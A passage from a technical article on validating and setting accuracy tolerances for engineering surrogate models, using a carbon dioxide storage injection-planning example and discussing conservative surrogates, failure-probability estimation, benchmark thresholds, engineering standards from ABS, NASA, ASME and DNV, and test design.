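Engineers can build the caution into the surrogate by shifting its predictions toward the safe side, instead of adding a margin to the limit. In 2010, Felipe Viana, Victor Picheny and Raphael Haftka proposed using cross-validation to choose the size of the shift. The engineer leaves out some of the training runs, fits the surrogate to the rest, predicts the missing ones, and repeats this until every run has been left out. From the errors, the engineer can work out how large a shift would have put the desired share of predictions on the safe side. This needs no simulator runs beyond the training set.

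*Conservative Surrogate Models for Optimization with the Active Subspace Method* (2024) adds the shift to the training data instead. It first makes the shift large enough for the surrogate to exceed the true constraint on average, then increases it until the surrogate does so with the desired probability. According to the paper, too large a shift takes the surrogate far from the real constraint. The storage operator would then reject good plans.

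The direction of a surrogate's error is especially important in a case Airbus has worked on, a system that warns pilots of a runway overrun. The system needs the aircraft's braking distance, but the approved physics model is too computationally demanding to run on board. A surrogate that overestimates the distance may cause a needless warning, but underestimating it could let an aircraft run off the runway. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) therefore defines a safe surrogate as one that overestimates the reference model with high probability.

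*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes neural networks trained on 544,000 runs of the reference model. With ordinary training, the mean squared error was 5.3, but the network failed to overestimate the braking distance in 55% of cases. This is unsurprising, since ordinary training penalises errors in both directions equally. Penalising underestimates more heavily only reduced the failure rate to 53%.

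The team then shifted every prediction upwards, just enough to remove all the underestimates in a separate set of 181,000 runs. The failure rate on test data fell to at most 1 in 100,000. They also proved that the failure rate is at most 4 in 10,000, at a confidence level of 99.9999999%. But the mean squared error rose to between 94 and 142, depending on the training method, so the typical error grew four- or fivefold. The best of these results came from a training method that accounted for the later shift.

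This kind of error rate applies to inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and Ducoffe stresses that its meaning depends on that choice. The assumption of random draws is easier to defend for landings than for injection plans, because nobody searches for the landing that the surrogate gets most wrong, while a search over injection plans comes close to doing that.

A guarantee for every input would avoid this problem. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, obtain one for functions that never decrease when an input increases. They divide the space of inputs into boxes and compute the reference function f at the top corner of each box, where every input is at its highest. Then they train a network g that also never decreases, and make sure that its value at the bottom corner of each box is at least f at the top corner. For any input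 x in the box,

g(x) ≥ g(bottom corner) ≥ f(top corner) ≥ f(x)

so the network cannot underestimate anywhere, including at a point that a search has picked.

Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on an aircraft simulation code with six inputs. An ordinary network had a root-mean-square error of 3.3 and overestimated 65% of the test points. The network guaranteed to overestimate had an error of 309. Most of this increase comes from deliberate overestimation, since a network trained on outputs raised by 300 had an error of 303. That network also overestimated every test point, but without a guarantee. They judged the results acceptable for their application.

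The assumption is plausible for injection rates. In the single-fluid flow equation, injecting more at any well raises the pressure everywhere, so the peak pressure can't fall. But the assumption does not hold for well positions, and it may fail once carbon dioxide and salt water share the pores. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, although the method reduces this number by using large boxes where the function is nearly flat.

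### Estimating a failure probability

Sometimes the plan is fixed and the task is to estimate how likely it is to fail when little is known about the rock. Let g be the pressure limit minus the peak pressure, so that a geological realisation fails when g is negative. The failure probability is the share of realisations that fail. Estimating a probability of about 1 in 1,000 to within 5% (one standard deviation) takes some 400,000 realisations, or about 90 years of simulator time at two hours each.

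Jakeman and colleagues note that models for design need to be accurate only along the optimiser's path, while models for risk assessment must predict well under many conditions. A surrogate used to estimate a failure probability has to cover all those conditions, but it needs high accuracy only near the failure boundary, because it only has to put each realisation on the correct side of the limit.

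Small errors there can change the answer a lot. Suppose g averages 2 MPa over the realisations, with a standard deviation of 1 MPa, so the true failure probability is 2.3%. A surrogate that underestimates every pressure by 0.2 MPa would give 1.4%. Random errors also shift the estimate. If the surrogate adds independent errors of 0.5 MPa, the predictions spread out and the estimate rises to 3.7%. If errors of the same size come from smoothing over real variation, the predictions bunch together and the estimate falls to about 1.0%. The surrogate would have an R² of 0.75 or more in all these cases.

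AK-MCS, a method that Echard, Gayton and Lemaire published in 2011, concentrates the simulator runs near the boundary. The name stands for active learning with kriging and Monte Carlo simulation, and kriging is another name for fitting a Gaussian process. For each input, a Gaussian process returns a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ that expresses its own uncertainty. The method works as follows:

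1. Draw a large population of possible inputs, without simulating them.
2. Simulate a small number of them and fit the Gaussian process to the results.
3. For every member of the population, compute U = |μ| / σ, the number of standard deviations between the predicted g and zero.
4. If the smallest U is below 2, simulate that member, refit, and return to step 3.
5. Once the smallest U is at least 2, count the share of the population with a negative μ. If the population is too small for a precise estimate, enlarge it and continue.

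U is low when the prediction is close to the limit or very uncertain, and either is a good reason to run the simulator. At U = 2, the chance that g has the opposite sign to μ is Φ(−2), or about 2.3%. The stopping rule therefore limits the chance of misclassifying any one member of the population to about 2.3%, provided that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are correct.

This does not limit the error in the failure probability to 2.3%. Suppose the population has 100,000 members, of which 100 fail and another 1,000 are safe but have U just above 2. The surrogate could be expected to count about 23 of those 1,000 as failures, which would overstate the probability by almost a quarter. Usually most members have a much higher U, so the estimate may settle well before the rule is satisfied. The more serious danger is that the Gaussian process gives too little uncertainty where its prediction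 is wrong, for instance because it models g as smooth and no run has landed in a small region where g drops below zero. U can then exceed 2 throughout that region, and the method stops without finding it. The engineer must also first describe the rock with a short list of numbers, because Gaussian processes can handle only a few inputs.

Another option is to accept an overestimate of the failure probability. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) reviews methods for this. In its examples with deliberately biased surrogates, a failure probability of 5% became 5.2% for a toy model and 10% for a truss. The review suggests that engineers need a criterion beyond the usual measures of fit to ensure that a surrogate is conservative in the regions that matter.

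### Thresholds set by experts

In some fields, specialists have already written down what they consider accurate enough. The benchmarking platform LIPS (Learning Industrial Physical Simulation) sets two thresholds for each measure of surrogate performance. A result that meets the stricter threshold is "great" and earns two points, a result that meets only the looser one is "acceptable" and earns one point, and a result that meets neither earns nothing.

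*Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (Leyli-abadi, Picault and colleagues, 2025) describes ML4PhySim, a competition on LIPS about electricity grids. Every 15 minutes, grid operators simulate the loss of one power line after another to see whether the remaining lines would overload. The organisers set the thresholds using grid experts' knowledge. Yagoubi and colleagues ran a similar competition, ML4CFD, on the airflow around wing sections, and published the thresholds from its preliminary edition. They say these were calibrated but don't explain how.

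| Competition and measure | Great | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: error in currents and power flows | below 2% | above 5% |
| Grid: violations of most physical laws | below 1% | above 5% |
| Grid: violations of energy conservation | below 5% | above 10% |
| Wing: mean relative error in lift | below 20% | above 50% |
| Wing: mean relative error in drag | below 100% | above 1,000% |
| Wing: rank correlation for lift | above 0.98 | below 0.94 |
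| Wing: rank correlation for drag | above 0.8 | below 0.5 |

The organisers gave some thought to the decision when they set the grid thresholds. They measured the error in currents only on the highest 10% of values, because low currents contribute little to the overall flow. Even so, an error rated "great" may be too large for a heavily loaded line. If the average error is 2% and the errors are normally distributed, a line predicted to be at 97% of its capacity has about a 1 in 9 chance of being overloaded. The drag thresholds would be far too loose for choosing between wings that differ by a few percent. They are more useful for distinguishing weak surrogates from very poor ones.

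In the grid competition, the winning entry scored 64.2 out of 100, against 62.5 for a fast physics solver and 33.5 and 37.6 for the organisers' two baseline neural networks. In the wing competition, the winner scored 84.7, the simulator OpenFOAM 82.5 and the baseline network 11.1. The simulators were the reference, so they had perfect marks for accuracy, but they lost points for being slow. The winning grid entry was a hybrid that solved the physical equations from a starting guess supplied by a neural network. The best purely data-driven entry among the three prizewinners scored 41.2.

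Adding accuracy and speed points together lets speed compensate for errors. One grid entry scored zero for accuracy but got the highest possible mark for speed, and its total of 47.7 would have placed it third if the organisers had not excluded it. An accuracy tolerance based on the decision the surrogate was meant to support would have ruled it out regardless of its speed.

Sharp thresholds also exaggerate small differences. On one of the physical laws, that a line cannot lose a negative amount of energy, two entries performed almost as well as the winner but missed the cut-off and got no points. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that such cases could guide changes to the thresholds in later competitions. An engineer facing a near miss can instead use the formula behind the tolerance to work out how much harm the extra error would do.

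### When nobody knows the gap

One objection is that the ranking formula requires the gap between the best plans, and an engineer who knew that gap would not need the surrogate.

The indifference zone, the smallest difference between plans worth caring about, helps determine how accurate the surrogate must be because it depends on money and not on the plans. But it can be stricter than necessary. If the best plan turns out to lead by 5%, a surrogate accurate enough to detect a 1% lead took more training runs than it needed to.

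Setting the tolerance in stages avoids much of this waste. In the first stage, the surrogate only has to discard plans that are clearly worse, so its tolerance depends on how many of the survivors the operator can afford to simulate. Suppose the operator keeps every plan whose predicted value is within two standard deviations of the leader's, where the standard deviation is that of the difference between two errors. For 1,000 plans with independent errors, the expected numbers are roughly these:

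| Surrogate error | Plans kept | Time to simulate them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 7 hours |
| 2% | 14 | 28 hours |
| 4% | 70 | 140 hours |

An operator who can spare a day or so of computing can therefore accept an error of about 2% without knowing any of the gaps. The truly best plan will usually be kept, because the surrogate would typically have to underestimate it by more than two standard deviations to eliminate it.

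In the second stage, the predictions for the surviving plans give a rough estimate of the gaps between them. These gaps are usually too small for the same surrogate to rank the plans reliably, so the operator either simulates all the survivors or refits the surrogate with new runs among them and sets a stricter tolerance. Making the tolerance much stricter than the simulator's own error helps little, unless that error is common to all the plans and cancels when they are compared. The operator also has to set each new tolerance before looking at that stage's test results, because otherwise the tolerance could be loosened until the surrogate passes.

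## What standards and regulators ask for

A tolerance sets how accurate a surrogate must be, but an operator also needs to know how much evidence to gather before trusting it. Engineering standards call for more evidence when a wrong answer could do more harm and when the decision depends more heavily on the model. Engineers wrote most of these standards for simulators, so applying them to a surrogate takes some interpretation.

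### Grading the decision

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) sets safety rules for ships and offshore structures. Its 2024 guidance on models is a recommended framework that users adapt to their own case. They apply it to one use of a model at a time, because a model that is harmless for one decision may be dangerous for another.

The user first grades the consequence of a wrong decision. It is low if the error would not endanger people, the structure or the environment, medium if it could eventually do so, and high if it could do so immediately. Users may add other kinds of harm, such as cost or delay.

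The next step is to grade the model's influence on the decision, for which ABS offers a sample formula:

influence = 2R + 2 − S

R describes how the model's results are used in the decision. It is 0 if the results only inform the decision, 1 if the model recommends something and a person decides, and 2 if the decision is fully automatic. S describes the other evidence. It is 0 if there is none, 1 if there is either limited data from the actual system or a similar one, or credible results from another model, and 2 if there is both ample data and another credible model. A total of 0 or 1 means low influence, 2 or 3 medium, and 4 or more high.

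A matrix then combines consequence and influence into a level of "criticality". If both have the same grade, criticality gets that grade too. High with medium gives high, and high with low gives medium. Medium with low gives either low or medium, depending on whether consequence or influence is medium. ABS strongly encourages users to follow its guidance when criticality is high, leaves the choice to them when it is medium, and sees no pressing need when it is low.

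In the running example, the grades might look like this:

| Use of the surrogate | R | S | Influence | Consequence | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding weak plans before simulating the rest | 2 | 0 | 6 (high) | low | medium |
| Setting the injection rates without a simulator run | 1 | 0 | 4 (high) | medium | high |
| Setting the injection rates after a simulator run | 1 | 1 | 3 (medium) | medium | medium |

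The surrogate has a lot of influence when it screens plans, because it discards most of the 1,000 candidates automatically and the operator has no other evidence about them. But the worst outcome is that the operator misses a good plan, which costs money and endangers nobody.

Setting the final injection rates is different, because too much pressure could crack the rock and eventually let carbon dioxide escape. Running the chosen plan in the simulator provides credible results from another model, which lowers criticality from high to medium. If the operator thought a breach could cause immediate danger, they would grade the consequence as high, and criticality would stay high even after the simulator run.

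The formula's weakness here is that it gives the same credit for any credible second model, however closely related the two models are. The simulator is an excellent check on the surrogate's errors, but it can't reveal errors in its own map of the rock, because the surrogate learned from the same map. An operator who relies on the simulator run should therefore grade the simulator too. Without field data, the simulator's S is 0, since a surrogate fitted to it is hardly independent evidence. Its influence is then 4, which returns the decision to high criticality, this time because of the simulator.

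### From criteria to an acceptance claim

Once the user knows the criticality, ABS recommends first setting the goal, which is to establish whether the model suits its intended use. The team breaks this goal into criteria, preferably numerical ones, and decides what evidence would show that the model meets each. After the tests, the team states which criteria the model has met and combines these statements into an overall acceptance claim. A designated technical authority then decides whether to use the model.

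For the storage site, one criterion could be that the surrogate's error in value is below the 1.27% worked out earlier. Another could be that the recommended plan stays under the pressure limit when the operator runs it in the simulator. ABS also recommends asking whether a physics-based analysis would be more appropriate than the model.

The choice of test conditions matters as well as the number of tests. ABS gives the example of a model that predicts the bending of a ship's hull, where a test near the middle of the ship, where bending is greatest, is more relevant than one near the bow, where it is close to zero. The equivalent for the surrogate is to test it where pressures are near the limit. ABS also advises that the range of test conditions should match the range in which people will use the model, when possible.

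The acceptance claim is either yes or no, but it can carry restrictions. For example, the operator might accept the surrogate only for injection rates within the range of its training runs, and only if a simulator run follows. Any change to the model, including new training data, means the operator has to reassess the claim. ABS expects users to verify any change, so an operator who refits the surrogate should not simply reuse the old claim.

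If the evidence falls short, ABS allows the team to collect different evidence, revise the criteria, or accept the model with limits on its use. Revising the criteria is the risky option because it changes the tolerance after testing. A change is easier to defend if the reason for it is unrelated to the test result, such as a correction to the estimated cost of a wrong choice.

ABS devotes only a short paragraph to surrogates, but its list of validation methods covers a surrogate checked only against a simulator. One method is to compare a model's outputs with those of "other known valid models", so the simulator must already have been shown to be valid. This is the only objective method listed for systems that nobody can observe. A model can earn the top validation grade on ABS's separate credibility scale only if its key outputs agree with data from a real system.

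### NASA, ASME and DNV

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) uses the same two dimensions as ABS, with five levels of each. Its matrix marks each combination red, yellow or green. Red uses are clear candidates for following the whole standard. For yellow uses, the project's managers and technical authority decide whether to follow it. Green uses have no critical need to follow it.

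A simulator run counts for less on this scale than on ABS's. If the surrogate is the only evidence, its influence is "controlling", the highest level. Credible results from another model lower it by one level, to "significant". That changes the colour from red to yellow for a decision with moderate consequences, but the colour stays red if the consequences are significant or catastrophic. The same simulator check could therefore reduce a storage site operator's burden under ABS's scheme but not under this one.

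NASA also grades validation from 0 to 4. The two highest levels require agreement with data from the real system. Level 2 requires agreement with "a sufficiently similar referent system", which may be a higher-fidelity model. A surrogate checked only against its simulator could therefore arguably reach level 2, but no higher. NASA gives no partial credit between levels and advises against combining validation grades with grades for other factors, such as data quality. As a result, even a very thorough comparison with the simulator cannot make up for missing data from the real system.

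In the handbook accompanying the standard, NASA (2026) says that a learned surrogate used for a critical decision must undergo the same credibility and risk evaluation as any other model. It calls the training data perhaps the most important evidence. Engineers should show that they have enough data to fit every model parameter and that the data include abnormal as well as normal conditions. They should also check the data for coincidental patterns.

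Following the advice about abnormal conditions would have exposed two problems described earlier: the injection runs never reached the pressure limit, and the wing data contained no failed simulations. It would not have exposed a false optimum that lies between normal training runs.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ). Of these, VVUQ 40, which covers medical devices, is the most similar to the ABS approach. Under VVUQ 40, the credibility a model needs should match how much people rely on it and the consequences of a wrong decision. The standard provides a framework for assessing the checks already done, but the assessment itself relies on "sound engineering judgment".

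A companion report, VVUQ 40.1, works through an example involving part of an artificial knee. Engineers use a computer model to find which size of the part is most likely to fail, then put that size through a physical fatigue test. This resembles using a surrogate to choose which plan to simulate, and it carries a similar risk. If the model picks the wrong size, a successful test provides little evidence about the size that is actually weakest.

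ASME's description of VVUQ 40 does not mention surrogates or specify whether another model can serve as the reference. VVUQ 20, which covers fluid flow and heat transfer, uses experimental data as the reference. Its method estimates a simulation's accuracy by comparing the simulation with those data and accounting for the uncertainty in both. Comparing a surrogate only with a simulator does not meet this standard because the comparison includes no experimental data.

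ASME has a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70 (formerly V&V 70), but no finished standard. ASME's overview *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists the subcommittee, but the March 2026 catalogue of ASME's published VVUQ standards contains nothing from it.

DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy equipment, treats simulators separately from learned models. Its *Assurance of simulation models* (DNV-RP-0513, 2021) covers only models built from first principles. The user evaluates the risk, derives the confidence level the model needs, and compares that level with the maturity of the model's supplier. According to a DNV presentation, the confidence level depends on the risk that the model "is fooling the user". The model is then verified and compared with reality.

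This document does not cover learned surrogates, even those trained entirely on data from a simulator that it does cover. DNV addresses data-driven models in a separate framework, DNV-RP-0510. It also has a recommended practice for machine-learning applications, DNV-RP-0665, which the standards catalogue GlobalSpec dates to October 2023. DNV describes the aim of this practice as ensuring that applications suit their intended purposes and operate within acceptable risk. The practice could apply to a surrogate, but DNV's description does not specify whether agreement with a simulator would be enough.

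iTeh's *Railway applications* describes a draft European standard that also ties checking to the stakes. It sets a target credibility for railway simulations based on the possible consequences and the complexity of the system.

### Recommendations for learned models

The 16 recommendations of Jakeman and colleagues, though not a standard, cover learned models in more detail than most standards do. One is to state in advance the conditions under which engineers will calibrate, test and use the model. These conditions often differ, and there tends to be less evidence for those closer to real use. In their example, a glacier model may be calibrated on the glacier's present surface speed, tested on how its edge moved over the past decade, and then used to predict its mass in 2100.

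For the storage site, this means writing down which injection rates, well positions and types of rock the surrogate covers. The operator can then program the search to reject any plan outside those limits. The limits are only a partial safeguard, because a plan can keep every input within its range and still combine them in a way that no training run resembles.

Another recommendation is to validate a model for its specific purpose. For optimisation, Jakeman and colleagues propose measuring how far the model's best solution is from the true one, or comparing it with a trusted reference solution. This test is much more demanding than average error, and more relevant. But finding the true best plan among the 1,000 candidates would take the 83 days of simulation that the surrogate was meant to avoid, so in practice an operator would run the test on a smaller problem.

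They also recommend reporting how engineers handled simulations that failed or gave abnormal results. Anyone who later searches the surrogate needs to know if failed runs were removed from the training data. When large values matter most, as with peak pressure, they suggest training with a penalty that treats overestimates and underestimates differently.

Comparing a surrogate with a simulator is still not validation as the standards define it. But for judging whether a surrogate is good enough to search, testing it against a reference optimum is more useful to an operator than the standards' general grades.

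### Regulators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews the models that reactor operators use to support their safety cases. Joshua Kaizer, a senior engineer there, has carried out more than 30 of these reviews and chairs ASME's subcommittee on machine learning. Kaizer's conference presentation, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, proposes a framework for learned models that predict physical quantities, but the Commission does not require it.

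Kaizer starts from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and asks whether the evidence reasonably demonstrates each one. He treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which engineers have knowledge beyond the current data. The same questions would therefore apply to a surrogate and its simulator, whereas DNV covers them in different documents.

Aviation guidance emphasises the conditions of use. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a learned model will operate and to show that their data cover those conditions. For the runway-overrun warning described earlier, these would include runway state and aircraft speed. This approach suits a model whose inputs come from the world better than one whose inputs an optimiser chooses.

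The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted its rules for carbon dioxide storage wells, known as Class VI wells, in 2010. An operator must predict with a computational model how far the carbon dioxide and the raised pressure will spread. The model must use detailed geological data, account for variations in the rock, and consider leakage through faults and old wells. The operator must also revisit the prediction at least every five years, using monitoring data. These modelling provisions do not mention surrogates. An operator could still use one to search for a plan, but would need to show that the prediction in the permit application meets all these conditions, which is easier with the simulator.

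### Fixed numbers or judgement

Most of these documents let the people involved decide how accurate a model must be. NASA's standard covers what a project must accomplish and communicate, but not how to do it, and ASME's VVUQ 40 relies on engineering judgement. The best argument for this approach is that how much an error matters depends on the decision, as the earlier comparison of R² values showed.

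Kaizer objects that expert judgement is itself "data-driven". Experts recognise the kinds of error they have seen before and may miss a new one. This is a serious concern for learned surrogates, which can fail in ways a simulator does not. The axioms still require some judgement, because someone has to decide when the evidence for each is good enough.

Anyone can check whether a surrogate meets fixed thresholds, like those in the power-grid competition, and a supplier cannot negotiate them after a bad result. A team that bases its own tolerance on the decision the surrogate will inform can get most of the same benefit by recording that tolerance before the tests and having someone outside the team approve any change.

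A regulator can also set a limit on the physical quantity, which then determines how accurate the model must be. The Class VI rules generally cap injection pressure at 90% of the pressure that would fracture the rock. If the rock fractures at 30 MPa, the cap is 27 MPa, whatever model the operator uses. An operator using the surrogate in the running example, with the margin worked out earlier for a 5% risk of a breach, could then accept only plans with a predicted pressure of about 26.2 MPa or less.

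## Testing the surrogate before it is used to search

Standards largely leave the choice of tests to the engineer. It makes sense to start with checks that need no new simulator runs, because a surrogate that fails them is not worth more simulator time. The next step is to run the simulator at new input points, some chosen at random and others in regions the search is likely to explore.

### Checks on the runs already in hand

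Cross-validation, in which the engineer predicts each training run from a surrogate fitted without it, gives a first estimate of the surrogate's error. Leaving out a tenth of the runs at a time takes ten refits. According to *Numerical studies of the metamodel fitting and validation processes* (2010), this estimate can be too high, partly because each refitted surrogate is fitted to fewer runs than the final one. Testing on fresh runs avoids this problem, but engineers can seldom do many of them, and a small test set tends to underestimate the error.

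Whether to use fresh runs or cross-validation depends on the simulator. *Comparison of surrogate-based uncertainty quantification methods for computationally expensive simulators* (2015) uses 1,000 fresh runs because its simulators need relatively little computation. At two hours a run, the same test would take the storage operator 83 days, as long as simulating every candidate plan. Cross-validation can also be slow, since refitting a large neural network ten times can take many hours.

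The engineer has to test the surrogate on whole simulator runs that were left out of training. One run may supply pressure maps for 30 dates, and a surrogate fitted to years 14 and 16 of a run can predict year 15 by interpolation, which is little evidence that it can predict the results of a new plan. Even then, the left-out runs come from the same distribution as the training runs.

Conservation of mass provides another check that needs no extra simulator runs. The carbon dioxide in the predicted saturation map, plus whatever has dissolved or left the modelled area, should equal the amount injected. If the wells have injected 20 million tonnes and the total comes to only 17 million, the prediction is missing 15% of the gas. A search can apply this check to every plan it evaluates.

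For a finer check, the engineer puts the predicted pressures and saturations into the simulator's equations and computes the imbalance in each cell. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (Etienam, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this imbalance as a penalty during training. A correct total is only weak evidence of accuracy, because the surrogate may put the right amount of gas in the wrong place. The check is also impossible for a surrogate that predicts only net present value.

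### Where to place the fresh runs

A random test set measures the average error over the distribution it came from. That suits uncertainty analysis, where the maps of the rock come from a known distribution. A search, however, ends up among a small share of unusually good plans.

Fekhari, Iooss and colleagues (2022), in *Model predictivity assessment*, make the choice explicit with a weight μ that expresses how much accuracy matters in each part of the input space:

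Q² = 1 − ∫ (y(x) − ŷ(x))² dμ(x) / ∫ (y(x) − ȳ)² dμ(x)

Here y(x) is the simulator's result for input x, ŷ(x) is the surrogate's prediction, and ȳ is the simulator's average result under the same weights. On a random test set with equal weights, the usual estimate of Q² is the ordinary R². For a search, most of the weight should go on good plans and plans near a limit.

Fekhari and colleagues warn that a small random test set may fall too close to the training runs or leave large areas empty. Placing the test runs in the gaps between training runs avoids both problems, but it overstates the average error because surrogates tend to be worst far from their training runs. They correct for this by weighting each test error individually, using a statistical model in which errors are small near the training runs and larger further away. They cite earlier numerical results in which this weighting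 mattered much more than the exact position of the test runs, as long as the runs filled the gaps.

Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, give a simpler rule, that the test runs should cover all of the input space where people will use the surrogate. Nobody knows beforehand where a search will go, but a trial search can help. The engineer searches the surrogate from several random starting points, saves the plans along the way, and simulates a few from the beginning, middle and end of each search. If the errors grow from one stage to the next, the search is moving toward plans that the surrogate predicts less accurately.

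In the running example, the operator could simulate the 20 plans with the highest predicted values, which takes 40 hours. The surrogate would overrate these plans by about 1.8% on average, with a standard error of 0.4%, so the operator would clearly see the bias. Twenty random plans would show an average error of zero, give or take 0.4%.

A plan that the simulator cannot run should count as a failed test. Leaving such plans out would have hidden the many failed wings in *WingBench*. If the engineer later refits the surrogate to the test runs, those runs no longer count as a test.

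### Worst cases, limits, rankings and slopes

A test report should give the largest error and the number of runs alongside the average error, because the largest error grows with the number of runs. If the surrogate's pressure errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 MPa, the largest underestimate should be about 1.1 MPa in 50 runs and 1.5 MPa in 500. An underestimate of 3 MPa in 50 runs would mean the errors are not normal and any margin based on the standard deviation is too small.

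Measuring the surrogate's errors near a limit requires extra simulator runs. If one random plan in ten has a peak pressure within 1 MPa of the limit, 50 random runs will include only about five such plans. The engineer can add more by choosing plans whose predicted pressure is near the limit. The most useful result is then the number of plans that the surrogate predicted would stay within the limit but that exceeded it in the simulator.

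The surrogate's ranking of the leading plans needs a separate test. In the running example, the correlation between predicted and simulated value is 0.93 over all 1,000 candidate plans, but only about 0.6 among the 20 with the highest predictions.

For a gradient search, the engineer should compare the surrogate's slopes with the simulator's. To do this, the engineer simulates a plan, changes one input slightly, simulates it again, and checks whether the surrogate predicts the same change. Checking every input takes one more run than there are inputs, so a schedule with five inputs needs six runs and a wing with 38 needs 39. A quicker test uses two runs, one at each end of a proposed search step. If the surrogate predicts an improvement but the simulated result is worse, the search is moving the wrong way. The step has to be large enough for the change to exceed the simulator's numerical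 noise.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the operator tests the surrogate on k random plans, and its error is within the tolerance on all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Runs, all passed | Upper bound on failure rate | Simulator time |
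|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 20 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 5 days |
| 100 | 3% | 8 days |
| 299 | 1% | 25 days |

A surrogate that passes all ten of ten runs could therefore still fail on a quarter of all plans. For larger tests, the bound is close to 3/k. If there is a single failure, the operator needs 93 runs in total, instead of 59, to show a failure rate below 5%. The operator must also choose the number of runs beforehand, because adding runs until the bound looks good enough will overstate the surrogate's reliability.

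The bound applies to another plan drawn at random in the same way, but not to one that an optimiser picked, because a 5% failure rate leaves about 50 bad predictions among 1,000 candidates and the search tends to select plans that the surrogate overrates. Ma and Zhao's two linear surrogates had nearly equal failure rates on random candidates but opposite results on the plans picked using them, so the failure rate on random candidates may be a poor guide to how a surrogate performs in a search.

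An operator could try to show that the surrogate probably has no bad predictions for the search to find. For a 95% chance that none of the predictions for 1,000 random candidates is bad, the failure rate can be at most about 1 in 20,000. Demonstrating that takes roughly 60,000 test runs without a failure, 60 times the number needed to simulate all the candidates.

Testing the search itself is more practical. If the operator repeats the whole search from ten random starting points and the surrogate is accurate on all ten plans it produces, the 26% bound does apply to the result of an eleventh search run in the same way. If the search or the surrogate changes, the bound no longer applies.

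### Testing a surrogate's error bars

Some surrogates return an estimate of their error with each prediction. A search can use the estimate to avoid plans whose predictions are likely to be wrong, but only if the estimate is accurate, so it needs testing too.

For a Gaussian process, Bastos and O'Hagan start by dividing each test error by the surrogate's predicted standard deviation. Most of these ratios should lie between −2 and 2. Many values outside that range suggest overconfidence, and large errors of the same sign in one region suggest the underlying trend is wrong there. The engineer can also count how many of the simulator's results fall inside the surrogate's 95% intervals.

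These checks look at each prediction separately, so they can miss errors that matter for ranking. Suppose the surrogate gives two similar plans a standard deviation of 1% each and a correlation of 0.9 between their errors. It overrates one by 1% and underrates the other by 1%. Neither error is unusual on its own, but the two differ by 2%, which is more than four times the 0.45% standard deviation implied for their difference.

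The Mahalanobis distance catches this:

D = (y − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (y − m)

where y is the list of simulated results, m is the list of predictions, and V is the table of variances and covariances that the Gaussian process assigns to its errors. D should be about equal to the number of test runs. For these two plans it is 20 instead of 2.

Bastos and O'Hagan demonstrate the test on a simple function with two inputs, using 20 training runs and 25 test runs. The individual errors looked fine, with 23 of the 25 test results inside their 95% intervals, but the Mahalanobis distance was 70, against an expected 25. They traced the largest discrepancies to low values of one input, which the training runs had hardly covered. After they refitted the surrogate to all 45 runs and five new ones, the distance on a fresh test set was much closer to its expected value, though still too high.

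mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, part of the documentation for a Gaussian-process software package, describes a common rule for such tests. A result in the outermost 5% of the expected distribution suggests a failure, and one in the outermost 0.1% is clear evidence. A distance of 70 would occur by chance a little under 1% of the time, so by this rule it only suggests a failure, even though the surrogate did turn out to be faulty.

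Neural networks usually come without error bars. In 2017, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell popularised deep ensembles, a simple way to add them. The engineer trains several networks from different random starting weights, averages their predictions, and uses the spread between them as a measure of uncertainty. The spread cannot show an error that all the networks share. Suppose each of five networks has a typical error of 2%, and three quarters of the error variance is common to all of them. The networks would typically differ from their average by about 1%, while the average itself would be off by about 1.8%. The engineer can compare the spread with errors on held-out runs to see how much it understates the error, and widen the error bars accordingly.

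Conformal prediction takes its margin directly from the errors on a calibration set, so it works with any surrogate. It requires the calibration runs and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Choosing a plan for its high prediction breaks this condition. In the running example, a margin of 3.3% covers the surrogate's overestimates on 95% of random plans, but it fails about 32% of the time on the plan with the highest prediction among 1,000 candidates. If the candidates' true values differ by only 1%, it fails about 99% of the time.

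In 2022, Clara Fannjiang and colleagues extended conformal prediction to proteins that a fitted model had helped to choose. Their method weights the calibration data by how likely the design procedure was to propose each case. This works if the procedure proposes designs at random with known probabilities, which most engineering searches don't do. The method also gives no useful interval for designs in regions with no calibration runs.

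All three kinds of error bar can fail outside the training distribution because they are based on runs that may not show how the system behaves there. At the storage site, for example, no training run reached the pressure limit, so stored mass always rose in proportion to the injection rate. A Gaussian process with a linear trend fits these runs almost perfectly, so it estimates a small variance and gives narrow error bars at higher rates too. The networks in an ensemble may all continue the same straight line and agree with one another. The conformal margin is also tiny because the calibration errors are tiny. All three error bars can therefore be narrow even at rates where the wells would hit their pressure limit.

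When the training runs do show the response curving, the methods differ more. A Gaussian process has the advantage that its error bars widen with distance from the runs, but how much they widen depends on a variance that it has to estimate. In the example from Bastos and O'Hagan, the estimated standard deviation rose from 1.8 to 2.2 after refitting, so the original error bars had been too narrow. An ensemble's spread often grows with distance too, but it isn't guaranteed to. The basic conformal margin stays the same everywhere. Learned warnings are no safer, since some of the *WingBench* classifiers did no better than chance on wings that a search had proposed.

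### A wing section with two inputs

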